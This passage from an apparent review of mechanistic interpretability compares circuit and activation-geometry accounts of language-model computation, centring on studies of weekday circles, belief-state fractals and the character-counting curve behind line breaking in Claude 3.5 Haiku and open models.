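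Researchers have offered different explanations for why a network with so many nonlinear steps would represent features as directions. Lee and colleagues describe a theory from Jiang and colleagues that the usual training objective promotes linear structure in the last layer. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, instead point to the architecture, in which the OV matrices and the final step to logits are both linear. If a part of the model reads a feature as a dot product $w \cdot h$, two activations that give the same reading can differ only at right angles to $w$, so everything that part receives about the feature lies along $w$. The argument is sound, but it assumes that the model reads the feature linearly, which is much of what needs explaining. An MLP can combine several readings nonlinearly, so a feature that only MLPs use need not lie along a single direction.

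Saurez and colleagues tested their theory on a small transformer that learned division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96. Models trained on such arithmetic often arrange the numbers in a circle. When the researchers replaced the final linear readout with an MLP, the model still reached about 95 per cent accuracy, but its embeddings formed no circle and a linear probe got only about 20 per cent right. In other runs with the MLP, the circle did appear and the probe succeeded. So linear structure can form without a linear readout, but the model can also learn a different solution.

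Linear structure also depends on the training data. Merullo and colleagues found linear relations between things that often appear together in that data, such as countries and capitals, but not between rarer pairs, such as companies and their chief executives. It remains unclear why experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers when the theory mostly concerns the last layer.

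### Circles and how researchers find them

A single direction is a poor fit for the days of the week, because a line has two ends and a week has none. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, extended the definition of a feature to several dimensions. They then used sparse autoencoders to search for features that do not break down into simpler ones, and found circles for days and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. On an ideal circle, day $k$ sits at

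$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\; \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right)$$

If a model represents the days of the week as points around a circle, adding two days means turning by two sevenths of the circle, which takes Saturday to Monday without a special rule for the end of the week. Engels and colleagues report that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles for this kind of sum. Other studies have found spirals for numbers and, in an older type of network, concentric shells for positions in a sequence.

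Researchers usually look for such shapes by the same procedure, and Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, give a clear example with Llama 3.1 8B. They chose the day of the week as their variable and wrote 20 sentence templates, such as "On Monday, she missed her train", which they filled with each of the seven days. For each day they averaged the residual stream over the templates, which gave seven points. PCA makes the arrangement of such points visible. They then fitted a smooth closed curve $\sigma(u)$ through the points in calendar order, where $u$ runs once around the week. To intervene, they replaced the activation $a$ at the weekday in a sentence about day $s$ with

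$$x = a + \sigma(u) - c_s$$

where $c_s$ is the average for day $s$. If $u$ is the position of another day, this swaps one day's average for the other's and keeps whatever is specific to the sentence. For values of $u$ between two days, it moves the activation to a part of the curve where there was no data.

Engels and colleagues had suggested that these gaps might represent times of day, because phrases such as "early morning" shifted a day's activation slightly towards its neighbour. But Gupta and colleagues found similar shifts with irrelevant phrases such as "notably dusty". When they steered the activation halfway to the next day in sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", the model's predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. Steering by the same distance off the circle, along a direction for "late" or "early", changed the prediction by one to two hours.

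The gaps between days did not represent uncertainty either. When a sentence was undecided between two days, the activation moved towards the centre of the circle and stayed in line with one of them. Moving the activation steadily around the curve at layer 2 hardly changed the output near each day but changed it quickly between days. Wurgaft and colleagues had earlier seen smooth changes, but they intervened close to the output.

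Seven clusters around a circle are still geometry, so these results don't refute the geometric view. But they show that researchers can be misled if they draw a curve through a few averages and treat it as a continuous quantity. Weekdays are discrete, and Gupta and colleagues leave open whether continuous variables such as colour behave differently. They also cite evidence that a model can represent a cyclic concept as a circle without using the circle in its computation.

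### Belief states

In most of this work, researchers find a shape and then interpret it. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in Their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues started from a theory that predicts the shape. They trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov processes, in which a hidden state changes at random and an observer sees only the symbol emitted at each step.

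One of their processes has three hidden states and three symbols. Suppose that at each step the state stays the same with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits its own letter (A, B or C) with probability 0.85 and each of the other letters with probability 0.075. To predict the next letter as well as possible, an observer has to keep track of how likely each hidden state is, given all the letters so far. These three probabilities are the belief state. Because they add up to 1, each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. When the observer sees symbol $x$, Bayes' rule changes the belief $b$ to

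$$b' = \frac{b\,T^{(x)}}{b\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

Entry $(i, j)$ of the matrix $T^{(x)}$ is the probability that a process in state $i$ moves to state $j$ and emits $x$. The vector $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. An observer who starts with no information and sees A has the belief (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If the next letter is B, the belief becomes (0.36, 0.59, 0.05).

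The beliefs for all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The transformer was trained only to predict the next symbol and was never shown this pattern, but the theory predicted that the fractal would appear in its residual stream. Shai and colleagues used linear regression to map the activation vectors to the beliefs that Bayes' rule gives for the same sequences, and the mapped activations reproduced the fractal.

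In the three-state process, the probabilities of the next symbol are a linear function of the belief, so a model could reproduce the fractal by representing only its next prediction. Shai and colleagues therefore also studied a process in which different beliefs can give the same prediction for the next symbol but different ones for later symbols. They found the belief geometry spread over several layers, so the transformer had kept distinctions that matter only for predicting later symbols. As with any probe, though, the regression may have found information that later layers don't use.

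Bayes' rule works through a sequence one symbol at a time, whereas an attention head reads all earlier positions at once and adds up what it copies. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what attention can do under this constraint. With the attention pattern fixed by position, each earlier symbol has to contribute independently of the others. A natural contribution is what an observer would believe after seeing that symbol alone, carried forward to the present:

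$$r_t = \pi + \sum_{s=1}^{t} \left(b^{(x_s)} - \pi\right) T^{\,t-s}$$

Here $\pi$ is the belief before any symbol, which in this process is one third for each state. The vector $b^{(x_s)}$ is the belief after seeing only symbol $x_s$, and $T$ is the sum of the matrices $T^{(x)}$, which describes how the hidden state moves when nobody sees the symbols. In the three-state process, each multiplication by $T$ shrinks the difference from $\pi$ by the same factor, which is 0.85 for the numbers above:

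$$r_t = \pi + \sum_{s=1}^{t} 0.85^{\,t-s} \left(b^{(x_s)} - \pi\right)$$

This specifies an attention head, apart from an overall scale. Its attention should fall by 15 per cent with each step back, and its OV matrix should write $b^{(x_s)} - \pi$ for the symbol at each position. In a process where the factor is negative, the weights would have to alternate in sign, which one head couldn't do because attention is never negative.

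For the sequence A, B, the formula gives (0.51, 0.63, −0.14), while the correct belief is (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). The formula's result includes a negative number, so it isn't a set of probabilities, and other parts of the model have to correct it. Piotrowski and colleagues found that the attention patterns, the OV vectors and the intermediate geometry of trained one-layer transformers matched their predictions in detail. In deeper models, later layers refined the result.

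In this case, researchers used a theory of the geometry to work out what to look for in the attention heads. But they also needed to know how attention works, so supporters of circuits could also count the result as evidence for their view. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) have since studied belief geometry in language models. Gupta and colleagues count that study among those that systematically changed a model's behaviour by intervening on such shapes.

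### Compactness, stability and the choice of variable

A good geometric description needs very few numbers. In the three-state process, two coordinates summarise everything relevant in a sequence of any length. A feature dictionary can need many more. In an example from Apollo Research, a sparse autoencoder used 500 features to approximate one curve.

Geometric descriptions can also carry over from one model to another, whereas a circuit diagram names particular neurons, heads or dictionary features. Maiorca (2026), in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, considers two networks that learn separately from the same images. One might represent a Persian cat with 512 numbers and the other with 2,048, and no individual number means the same in both. To compare them, researchers can choose a set of reference inputs $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and describe every other input $x$ by its angles to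 them:

$$r(x) = \left(\cos\left(h(x), h(a_1)\right), \dots, \cos\left(h(x), h(a_n)\right)\right)$$

These values stay the same if one rotates or rescales the whole space. They agree well enough across networks that researchers can join the first part of one network to the last part of another without training the combination. Maiorca reports that researchers can also align the geometry of brain scans from different people who experience the same stimuli. Some of this geometry survives a random projection to fewer dimensions. According to *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), this is one reason neuroscientists can study it with indirect measurements of neural activity.

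Stability is limited evidence that a shape explains behaviour. Gupta and colleagues point out that such shapes can arise from statistical regularities in the training data, so models with similar data may share a shape whether or not they use it. A prompt that describes a walk on a grid can also produce a grid in the activations, which the model may not use. Circuits can be stable across models too. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) list the universality of features and circuits among the main assumptions of mechanistic interpretability, and the similar state-and-capital circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B fit that assumption. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that directions can drift from one layer or language to another within a single model.

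The most obvious weakness of this approach is that researchers must usually know which variable to look for before they start. They would average activations by weekday, for example, only if they already suspected that weekdays mattered. Researchers who had tried only "black" and "white" in the Othello model might have concluded that it had no linear representation of the board. Shai and colleagues knew the hidden states because they had chosen the process that generated the data, but nobody has a list of the hidden states behind ordinary text. Zou and colleagues can use unlabelled texts, but their template must still name the concept. The search by Engels and colleagues is a partial exception because it finds candidate shapes without a variable chosen in advance. However, it relies on sparse autoencoders, and researchers must still work out what each shape represents.

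## The view that both describe one computation: counting characters in a line

In emails, source code and court rulings with a fixed line width, each line ends at the last word that fits. A language model receives such text as a sequence of tokens, without their lengths in characters, so it cannot see the margin as a person can. Many models still break the lines in the right places. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They describe the computation both as a circuit of features and as a series of operations on curves, and argue that both descriptions are correct. Their study is the most developed case for the view that circuits and activation geometry describe one computation.

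### The task and its circuit

One of Gurnee and colleagues' prompts has lines of at most 50 characters and stops after "element with atomic number 13, also called". The last line then has 42 characters. Adding a space and the next word, "aluminum", would bring it to 51, so the model should break the line. If the atomic number is 50, the next word is "tin", which fits. The prompt doesn't include the width, so the model has to infer it from the earlier lines. Gurnee and colleagues also wrapped a collection of prose to widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, Haiku predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability at every width.

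In the attribution graph for the aluminum prompt, features for the lengths of individual tokens feed two groups of features, one that tracks the position in the current line and one that tracks the width of the previous line. About a third of the way through the model, these two groups together activate "boundary detectors", which respond when little room is left in the line, whatever the next word is. Later, the boundary detectors combine with features for the word the model is about to write. The most influential feature in the graph is a "break predictor", which activates when that word would not fit. Its two largest inputs are a boundary detector and a "say aluminum" feature. The break predictor raises the score of a line break and lowers the score of "aluminum". Other features suppress the line break when a word only just fits.

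This gives the order of the steps but not how the model compares the count with the width, because the comparison happens in attention heads and an attribution graph treats attention patterns as fixed. The researchers therefore traced which pairs of features made a head attend where it did. The strongest pair was a feature for "the previous line was 40 to 60 characters long" and one for "the current count is 35 to 50". Several count features were often active at once with different strengths, so the researchers suspected the features were pieces of a curve.

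### Ten features and one curve

Ten features in a 10-million-feature crosscoder respond to the number of characters since the last line break. Each is active over a limited range of counts, and neighbouring ranges overlap. Two were active on the word "called", one with a range of roughly 35 to 55 characters and the other roughly 45 to 65. The ranges widen as the count grows. The features resemble "place cells" in animals, each of which fires when the animal is in a particular part of its surroundings.

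As a line gets longer, one feature weakens while the next strengthens, so the activation vector moves gradually from one feature's direction towards the next. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream at layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150 and ran PCA on the 150 averages. Six components captured 95 per cent of the variance. In this six-dimensional subspace the averages form a twisting curve, which looks like a helix in the first three dimensions. The researchers then rebuilt the activations from the ten features alone and got nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near the features' directions. Ten features can represent 150 counts because the model combines two or three neighbouring features at a time.

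A single "count" direction would work badly for the model, even though a linear regression on the stream could account for 98.5 per cent of the variation in the count. To keep 42 distinct from 43 despite noise, the steps between counts would have to be large, and with 150 counts in equal steps, the vectors for long lines would be very long. The rescaling before each layer would then remove most of the differences in length. On a curve, all the vectors can have similar lengths and still point in different directions. Giving each of the 150 counts its own perpendicular direction would take up far more of the stream than the task needs.

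Squeezing 150 counts into six dimensions has a visible side effect. The vectors for neighbouring counts point in similar directions, those for more distant counts point in partly opposite ones, and those further away still become slightly similar again. The researchers call this "ringing" and explain it with an idealised case, in which the counts form a closed ring and each should resemble only its neighbours. The best approximation in six dimensions, once the overall average is subtracted, uses three waves:

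$$v_i = \left(a_1\cos\omega i,\; a_1\sin\omega i,\; a_2\cos 2\omega i,\; a_2\sin 2\omega i,\; a_3\cos 3\omega i,\; a_3\sin 3\omega i\right)$$

$$v_i \cdot v_j = \sum_{m=1}^{3} a_m^2 \cos\left(m\,\omega\,(i-j)\right)$$

Here $v_i$ is the vector for count $i$, $\omega$ is a full turn divided by the number of counts, and $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ are the sizes of the three cosine waves. When $i$ equals $j$, all three cosines are 1. As $i$ and $j move apart, the waves go out of phase, and their sum drops below zero before partly recovering.

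This arrangement also lets a single matrix slide the whole curve along itself. To add $s$ characters to every count, the matrix rotates the first pair of coordinates by $\omega s$, the second by $2\omega s$ and the third by $3\omega s$. An attention head can therefore make the same shift. Most curves that pack many points into a few dimensions do not allow this. Haiku's curve is close to the ideal one, since waves of this kind explained at most 10 per cent less of its variance than the same number of principal components. The ideal curve leaves out the widening of the ranges.

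### How attention heads compare two counts

The model stores the current count at the current word and the previous line's width at the newline token that ended that line. To compare them, it needs an attention head to bring them together. Gurnee and colleagues trained probes to find a direction for every count and every width. In the residual stream, each count was most similar to the width of the same size, but the highest cosine similarity was only about 0.25. They then multiplied the count directions by the query matrix of one "boundary head" and the width directions by its key matrix. Each count was now most similar to a slightly larger width, and the best matches had a cosine similarity of about 1. A randomly chosen head from the same layer produced almost no pattern.

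The boundary head therefore rotates one curve onto the other with a small offset. It attends to the newline when the line is nearly full. One head can do this for lines of any width because the rotation shifts every count by about the same amount.

A toy model with only two dimensions, which is an illustration and far simpler than Haiku, shows why the rotation is useful. Suppose that the model places counts and widths on a circle, 6 degrees further round for each character. A head turns every count forward by 30 degrees, or 5 characters, and takes its dot product with the width. For count $i$ and a width of 50, the score is

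$$\cos\left(6\,(50 - i - 5)^\circ\right)$$

| Characters so far | Angle between count and width after the turn | Score on the circle | One-dimensional product (count × 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 90° | 0 | 1,500 |
| 42 | 18° | 0.95 | 2,100 |
| 45 | 0° | 1 | 2,250 |
| 55 | 60° | 0.5 | 2,750 |

The score on the circle peaks five characters before the limit. If the model stored each count as a single number, the head could only multiply the count by the width, and the product would keep rising past the limit. Rescaling or shifting the count and width first would not produce a peak either. The circle repeats every 60 characters, so counts of 45 and 105 get the same score. A curve with more dimensions can avoid this problem.

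One head is not enough even in the toy model, because counts of 42 and 48 are both three characters from its peak and both score 0.95. A second head with an offset of 15 gives them 0.74 and 0.21, so the two scores together are enough to distinguish them. Haiku has the same problem and a similar solution. One of its boundary heads gives nearly the same output with 5 characters left as with 17. This head's output varies most when 0 to 10 or 15 to 20 characters remain, a second head's when 10 to 20 remain, and a third's when 5 to 15 remain. Each head's output lies almost on a straight line, but the sum of the three is a two-dimensional curve along which the possible distances are evenly spaced. The model has several such groups of heads, usually of about three each, in different layers.

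### Building the curve and reading it

The counts come mostly from attention heads in the first two layers, which affect the count about four times as much as the MLPs do. For roughly the first four tokens of a line, one of these heads attends only to the preceding newline. During this stretch, its output favours counts from 5 to 20 and suppresses counts from 30 to 80. Further along the line, it spreads its attention over the last four to eight tokens. If it does not attend to the newline at all, about eight tokens have gone by, so it outputs an estimate of about 40 characters. It lowers the estimate if the tokens are short and raises it if they are long.

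Other heads do the same with different starting points. Each first-layer head's output lies almost along a straight line, but the sum of these outputs forms a curve. A single head can't easily produce a curve because its output is a weighted average of linearly transformed inputs, so any strong curvature must already be in the inputs. Five first-layer heads predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect, and 11 heads from the first two layers reach 0.97.

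In the last step, the model computes whether the next word fits on the line. At about 90 per cent of the model's depth, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each number of characters left and for each length of the next word. The two sets of averages lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces. If one adds a vector for the characters left to a vector for the word's length, a flat boundary separates the sums where the word fits from those where it doesn't. Later parts of the model can therefore use one dot product and a threshold to test whether the word fits.

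On real text this boundary reached an AUC of 0.91, meaning that it correctly ranks a random pair of positions, one where the line should break and one where it shouldn't, 91 per cent of the time. Some of the errors occur because Haiku predicts a different next word from the one in the text. The researchers also think the model must do something more complicated for words that take several tokens, but they could not observe it.

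### Interventions and visual illusions

The evidence so far comes from probes, averages and weights. To test whether the model uses the count subspace, the researchers removed it at an early layer. Predictions became much worse only where the correct next token was a newline. Removing the two-dimensional subspace for the number of characters left in the line had the same effect.

They also changed the count itself. At the end of the aluminum prompt, they replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for another count, much as Gupta and colleagues later did with weekdays. They made this change at three neighbouring layers and on the last two words, "also" and "called", setting the count six characters lower on "also" to keep the two consistent. A swap within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change whether the model broke the line, and so was a similar swap of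 the count of characters remaining.

These experiments show that the subspaces represent the counts the model uses to decide when to break a line. They can't establish whether features or curves are the better description, because moving an activation along the curve also changes which features are active.

The "visual illusions" test a different part of the account. Looking for other uses of the counting heads, the researchers found that some of them, which normally attend from one newline to the previous one, also attend to "@@", a separator in files that list changes to source code, where restarting the count may make sense. When the researchers put "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line, the heads attended to it and the model's newline prediction was disrupted. Inserting "@@" also disrupted the model's answer when the prompt explicitly asked which of two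 lines was shorter.

They then tried 180 pairs of characters in the same places. Most moderately lowered the probability of a newline from 0.79, and the newline usually remained the most likely token. The few pairs with a large effect were mostly separators or came from code, and pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to have a larger effect. This supports the circuit explanation more than the geometric one, because the effect of "@@" follows from what the heads attend to but could not be predicted from the shape of the curve.

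### Duality and the complexity tax

Gurnee and colleagues call the relation between the two descriptions a duality. In one description, the count is a set of feature activations, and a boundary head is a table of weights between count features and width features. In the other, the count is a position on a curve and the head is a rotation.

The toy circle can be rewritten in the same way. Suppose it has 12 count features, one for every fifth character, and 12 matching features for widths. A count of 42 lies between the features for 40 and 45, and the exact mixture is 0.618 of the first and 0.416 of the second. With a width of 50, the head's weight is 0.866 for the feature at 40 and 1 for the feature at 45. The score is then

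$$0.618 \times 0.866 + 0.416 \times 1 = 0.951$$

which is the same value that the rotation gives. But the full table has 144 weights, while the rotation has one number, the offset of 5 characters. Someone with only the table could predict every score and still not notice that all the entries follow one rule.

The researchers call this extra burden a "complexity tax". They regard a true and understandable list of features and connections as a real achievement, especially since dictionary learning can find it automatically. But if the model has further structure, an explanation that stops at the list is more complicated than it needs to be. Describing the curve removes part of the burden here, and other simplifications, such as hierarchies of features, might do so elsewhere.

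Describing the computation with features adds complexity, but it helped the researchers understand line breaking. They had first tried probes and patching alone, partly to test whether features were useful, and made little progress. They trained probes on mixtures of the character count and the line width because they didn't know to separate the two. They also didn't expect the width to appear only at newline tokens, and they looked for single directions when the counts lay on curves. They corrected these mistakes using the attribution graph. Even then, dozens of features looked vaguely related to newlines, and the researchers could tell them apart only after testing them on text they had wrapped themselves.

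After the researchers found one boundary head, they also used the geometry to predict correctly that there had to be others, because one head could not supply enough curvature. Each description therefore led to discoveries that the other had not, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only one of them explains the behaviour.

Gurnee and colleagues claim only that features and their interactions can "sometimes" be described equally well by curves and their transformations. In their study this worked for quantities with a known scale, such as the number of characters, because they could sort the activations by value and average them. They warn that the approach takes a lot of researchers' time and becomes difficult for concepts with no obvious scale. They relied on features alone for the steps that concern meaning, such as choosing "aluminum" as the next word. They left open how the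 model combines several earlier lines into one estimate of the width.

Even for the count, the two descriptions do not contain quite the same information. Three of the crosscoder's features are active at around 20 to 45 characters. One responds at all line widths, another responds more strongly on wide lines, and the third responds more strongly near the end of a line. Averaging over all tokens with a count of 30 removes these differences, so the curve does not show them. The features also lose some information because they reconstruct the activations with errors.

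The geometric account also relies partly on circuit analysis. It explains the behaviour by what particular attention heads do to the curves, and the researchers found the first boundary head with the help of the attribution graph. The study is therefore better evidence for combining the two kinds of analysis than for replacing circuits with geometry.

### The same count in open models

Anthropic has not released the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so few outsiders can check results on it. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated some of the measurements on open models, using 1,000 web documents wrapped to 150 characters. The GPT-2 models predicted 12 to 20 per cent of the line breaks correctly, compared with 71 to 78 per cent for Gemma 2. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model reached 64 per cent while the much larger GPT-2 XL reached 20, so size was not the main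 reason for the difference, and the training data may matter more.

In most of the models, the average activations formed a smooth curve in order of count. Three components held 97 per cent of the variance in Llama 3.1 8B, while six held 95 per cent in Haiku. The count was easiest to read somewhat later than in Haiku, most often between layers 3 and 6 and once as late as layer 18. Sparse autoencoders for Llama and Gemma 2 contained features with overlapping ranges, much like Haiku's, that together reproduced most of the curve.

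T-Tech did not intervene on the models, so its results show that the shape is common but not that it has the same role. A readable count in the activations did not guarantee good line breaks. The 160-million-parameter Pythia model had a fairly readable count ($R^2$ of 0.74) but got only 36 per cent of the breaks right. The Gemma 3 models got 64 to 75 per cent right, although the best probe on the 4-billion-parameter model reached an $R^2$ of only 0.49. Some details may also depend on the test. For example, the helix in the stronger models makes a full turn about every 155 characters, close to the 150-character width that all the documents shared.

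In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) did intervene on Llama 3.1 8B. They found a helix at layer 5, where three components accounted for 96.8 per cent of the variance in the averages. Removing these three dimensions made the model's line breaks much less accurate, whereas removing three random dimensions had little or no effect. The curve therefore matters for the behaviour in this model too.

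Todd and colleagues then tested whether a cleaner helix would make the model better at the task. The original model's first predicted line break missed the right place by 13.5 characters on average. Training a small set of added weights on the correct line breaks cut this error to 4.6 characters. They also trained a version only to bring its layer-5 activations closer to an ideal helix, without scoring its output. Its error fell to 7.3 characters, and with five or more earlier lines to learn from, it did almost as well as the version trained on correct line breaks.

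A further experiment complicates the geometric account, which that result seems to confirm. When the researchers copied only the helix coordinates from either trained model into the original one, the error fell only to 12.9. Copying activations from later layers, or from another low-dimensional subspace, recovered much of the improvement. Ordinary training also helped most, though it raised the helix's fit to the ideal shape only from 0.69 to 0.73. Training on the geometry raised the fit to 0.93 but helped less. The helix is thus necessary for good line breaks in Llama, but most of what the training improved lies outside those three dimensions. This suggests that a tidy curve can be an incomplete description of what a model uses, though it doesn't refute the duality in Haiku, where the curve had six dimensions.

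### Counting down to other endings

The comparison of two curves also occurs in tasks other than line breaking. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, asked Llama 3.1 70B Instruct for sentences of a given length ending in a given word, such as a ten-word sentence ending in "telescope". They copied activations between prompts with different target lengths and found that layer 18 was the last layer at which the model used the target length from the prompt. Three attention heads in that layer read it. One is most active fairly early in the sentence, another becomes more active from around the middle, and the third peaks at the end. Their combined output is largest just before the target.

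The model uses the same heads when the prompt doesn't state a length. If a prompt contains two random strings of equal length, the model predicts that a third string will end at that length too. Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the activations at the closing marks of the first two strings with those from a prompt with shorter strings. The model then predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length.

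In these heads, the keys for different target lengths lie on one curve and the queries for different positions lie on another. Two of the heads match each position most closely with the target length equal to it, while the third is skewed towards longer targets. The similarities also show ringing, as in Haiku. All three heads share the same keys, so they must differ in how they form their queries.

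The researchers next built probes from the heads' outputs and ran them on ordinary text. The probes responded near the end of tweets in news articles, cells in text tables and strings of fixed length such as SHA-256 hashes. This suggests that the heads have a general role, though the researchers chose the examples they found interesting and did not intervene on them.

Dunefsky and colleagues found the heads using patching without an attribution graph, an approach that had not worked for line breaking. Their task was easier to analyze because the target length was a single token in the prompt that they could change directly. Two of the three researchers had also worked on the earlier study and knew what such a mechanism might look like.

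### Where the pattern changes or breaks down

Results for other ordered quantities are more mixed. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) studied how two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B represent bracket nesting depth, code indentation, the row and column of a table cell, and the size of numbers in text. For bracket depth and table columns, a single component held more than 90 per cent of the variance in the averages. Indentation needed two or three components. Number size needed four or five, and neither the averages nor the features showed a clear order, although a probe could still partly read the size. Bassi and Tomar suggest that clean curves appear when a model can get the quantity from the current token, and that quantities that depend on other positions or on meaning have messier shapes.

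The result for brackets is weaker than it looks. In the smaller Gemma model, the averages for depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical and only depth 0 stood apart. One component can then hold most of the variance just by separating "outside any brackets" from everything else, which doesn't require counting depth.

Bassi and Tomar also measured how much each head distorts the distances between the averages. For indentation, Qwen's heads distorted the distances far more than the Gemma models' heads did, and Qwen's most active heads kept the levels in order. For number size, Qwen's heads distorted the distances almost as much but lost the order. These scores don't test for Haiku's mechanism directly, because a pure rotation leaves all distances unchanged and so would score zero. The researchers also didn't measure effects on the models' output. When they swapped values within the main subspaces,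 they checked only whether a probe could still read the quantity.

The most direct challenge to a neat correspondence between features and geometry is that features do not always divide a curve cleanly. In Haiku, dictionaries of different sizes divided the count in nearly the same way, which suggests that the ten ranges are more than an accident of training. But Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found a less orderly pattern when they trained five types of sparse autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and examined curves for quantities such as years, temperatures and days of the week. Ideally, a small fixed group of features would span the subspace that contains a curve, or each feature would cover one stretch of it. They found a mixture they call "dilution", in which many partly redundant features share the curve. Adding features kept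 improving the reconstruction even when there were many more features than dimensions occupied by the curve. On the curve for years, some features responded to the last digit and so became active once every decade, while others responded to the decade.

The shape was still present in the features taken together, so dilution doesn't contradict the claim that features and curves can describe the same activations. But it makes it harder to translate between the two descriptions. In Haiku, researchers could line up ten features by the counts they responded to, whereas with dilution they would first have to discover which features belong together.

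Bhalla and colleagues tried to do this automatically. Features whose directions were similar did not reliably belong to the same curve, so they looked at which features were active together. They recorded each feature $i$ as $s_i = 1$ when active and $s_i = -1$ when inactive, and fitted a model from physics to the combinations:

$$\log p(s) = C + \sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j$$

Here $p(s)$ is the probability of a combination $s$, and the constant $C$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The numbers $h_i$ account for how often each feature is active. A positive $J_{ij}$ means two features tend to be active together beyond what the other features explain, and a negative one means they tend to exclude each other. Both can be signs of a shared curve, since features for different stretches of it are rarely active together. Grouping features with strong links of either kind recovered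 the known curves for temperature and colour, and revealed one that nobody had looked for, which tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is. This is a step towards the automatic methods that Gurnee and colleagues had called for, but Bhalla and colleagues describe it as an unreliable workaround because features that respond to several things at once blur the groups.

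## Whether circuits and geometry are different levels of explanation

Gurnee and colleagues treat features and curves as two descriptions of one computation. A looser way to reconcile circuits with activation geometry is to say that they cannot conflict because they are different levels of explanation, like chemistry and biology. Researchers who speak of levels disagree about which is higher. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, place the geometry of whole populations of units "one level up in complexity" from circuits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, place features, which are usually directions in activation space, below the circuits they make up.

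They may mean different things by "level". In *Levels*, the philosopher of science Craver (2015) lists uses of the word for sizes, processing, organisation, implementation and whole sciences, and warns that what holds for one use may not hold for another. Three uses matter here.

### Three meanings of "level"

In *Vision*, the neuroscientist Marr (1982) separated three questions about any information-processing system: what it computes and why, which representation and algorithm it uses, and which physical parts carry them out. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) applies these questions to a cash register. At the computational level, it adds. At the level of algorithm and representation, it might use decimal numerals, add the last digits first and carry to the next column. At the implementation level, it might be mechanical or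 electronic. Marr did not think the levels were fully independent, because the choice of algorithm depends on the hardware as well as the task. A transformer's architecture also limits which algorithms it can use, since an attention head cannot assign negative attention weights.

Levels of a mechanism relate wholes to their parts. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, give the example of a neuron. Neuroscientists can treat its firing as a single step in a larger mechanism, or they can explain the firing by the opening and closing of ion channels. Both accounts describe mechanisms. Such levels exist only within a particular system so, as *Levels of Organization* points out, it makes little sense to compare the level of a human brain with that of a glacier.

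"Level" can also mean how much detail a description leaves out. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird has learned to peck at anything red. If the bird pecks at a crimson target, saying that it pecked because the target was crimson wrongly suggests that it would have ignored a scarlet one. Saying that it pecked because the target was red is less precise but explains the behaviour better.

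Circuits and curves fall in different places on the three schemes:

| | Marr's levels | Parts and wholes | Detail left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit of attention heads | Implementation if it only lists the heads, algorithm if it states what each one does | A whole with heads as its parts | How each head does its job |
| Circuit of features | Algorithm and representation | A whole with features as its parts | Little in a graph with hundreds of nodes, much in one with a few supernodes |
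| Curve within a layer | Representation | The possible states of one part, or a whole that several heads build together | Little if it gives every point, much if it gives one rule for moving along the curve |

Even researchers who use Marr's scheme apply it differently. He et al. assign circuits to the level of implementation and sparse autoencoders to the level of algorithm and representation, so a circuit made of sparse-autoencoder features would belong to both. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reserve implementation for the matrix multiplications and the hardware that runs them, about which researchers already know nearly everything, and this places circuits at the level of the algorithm. Either way, the scheme gives no reason to place a curve at a higher level than the operations on it, because representation and algorithm share a level. They belong together in the cash register example because the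 rule for carrying works for decimal numerals but not for Roman ones. Similarly, an attention head in Claude 3.5 Haiku can use rotation to compare a count with a line width only because both lie on suitable curves. The Hopfieldian view also combines representation and algorithm, since it explains behaviour by spaces and the transformations between them.

*Competence, Computation, and Mechanistic Levels* objects that brains and computers have too many mechanistic levels for a simple division into algorithm and implementation. An induction head, for example, carries out one step of a larger algorithm, and its matrices carry out a smaller algorithm.

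The scheme of parts and wholes works well for heads but poorly for curves, because a curve is a set of states that the residual stream can be in. Asking whether a curve is at a higher or lower level than a head is like asking whether a piston's range of movement is at a higher or lower level than the piston. One could instead treat the subspace containing the curve as a part, alongside the heads that write to it and read from it. Haiku's count curve can also be treated as a whole, since several heads each contribute a nearly straight piece of it.

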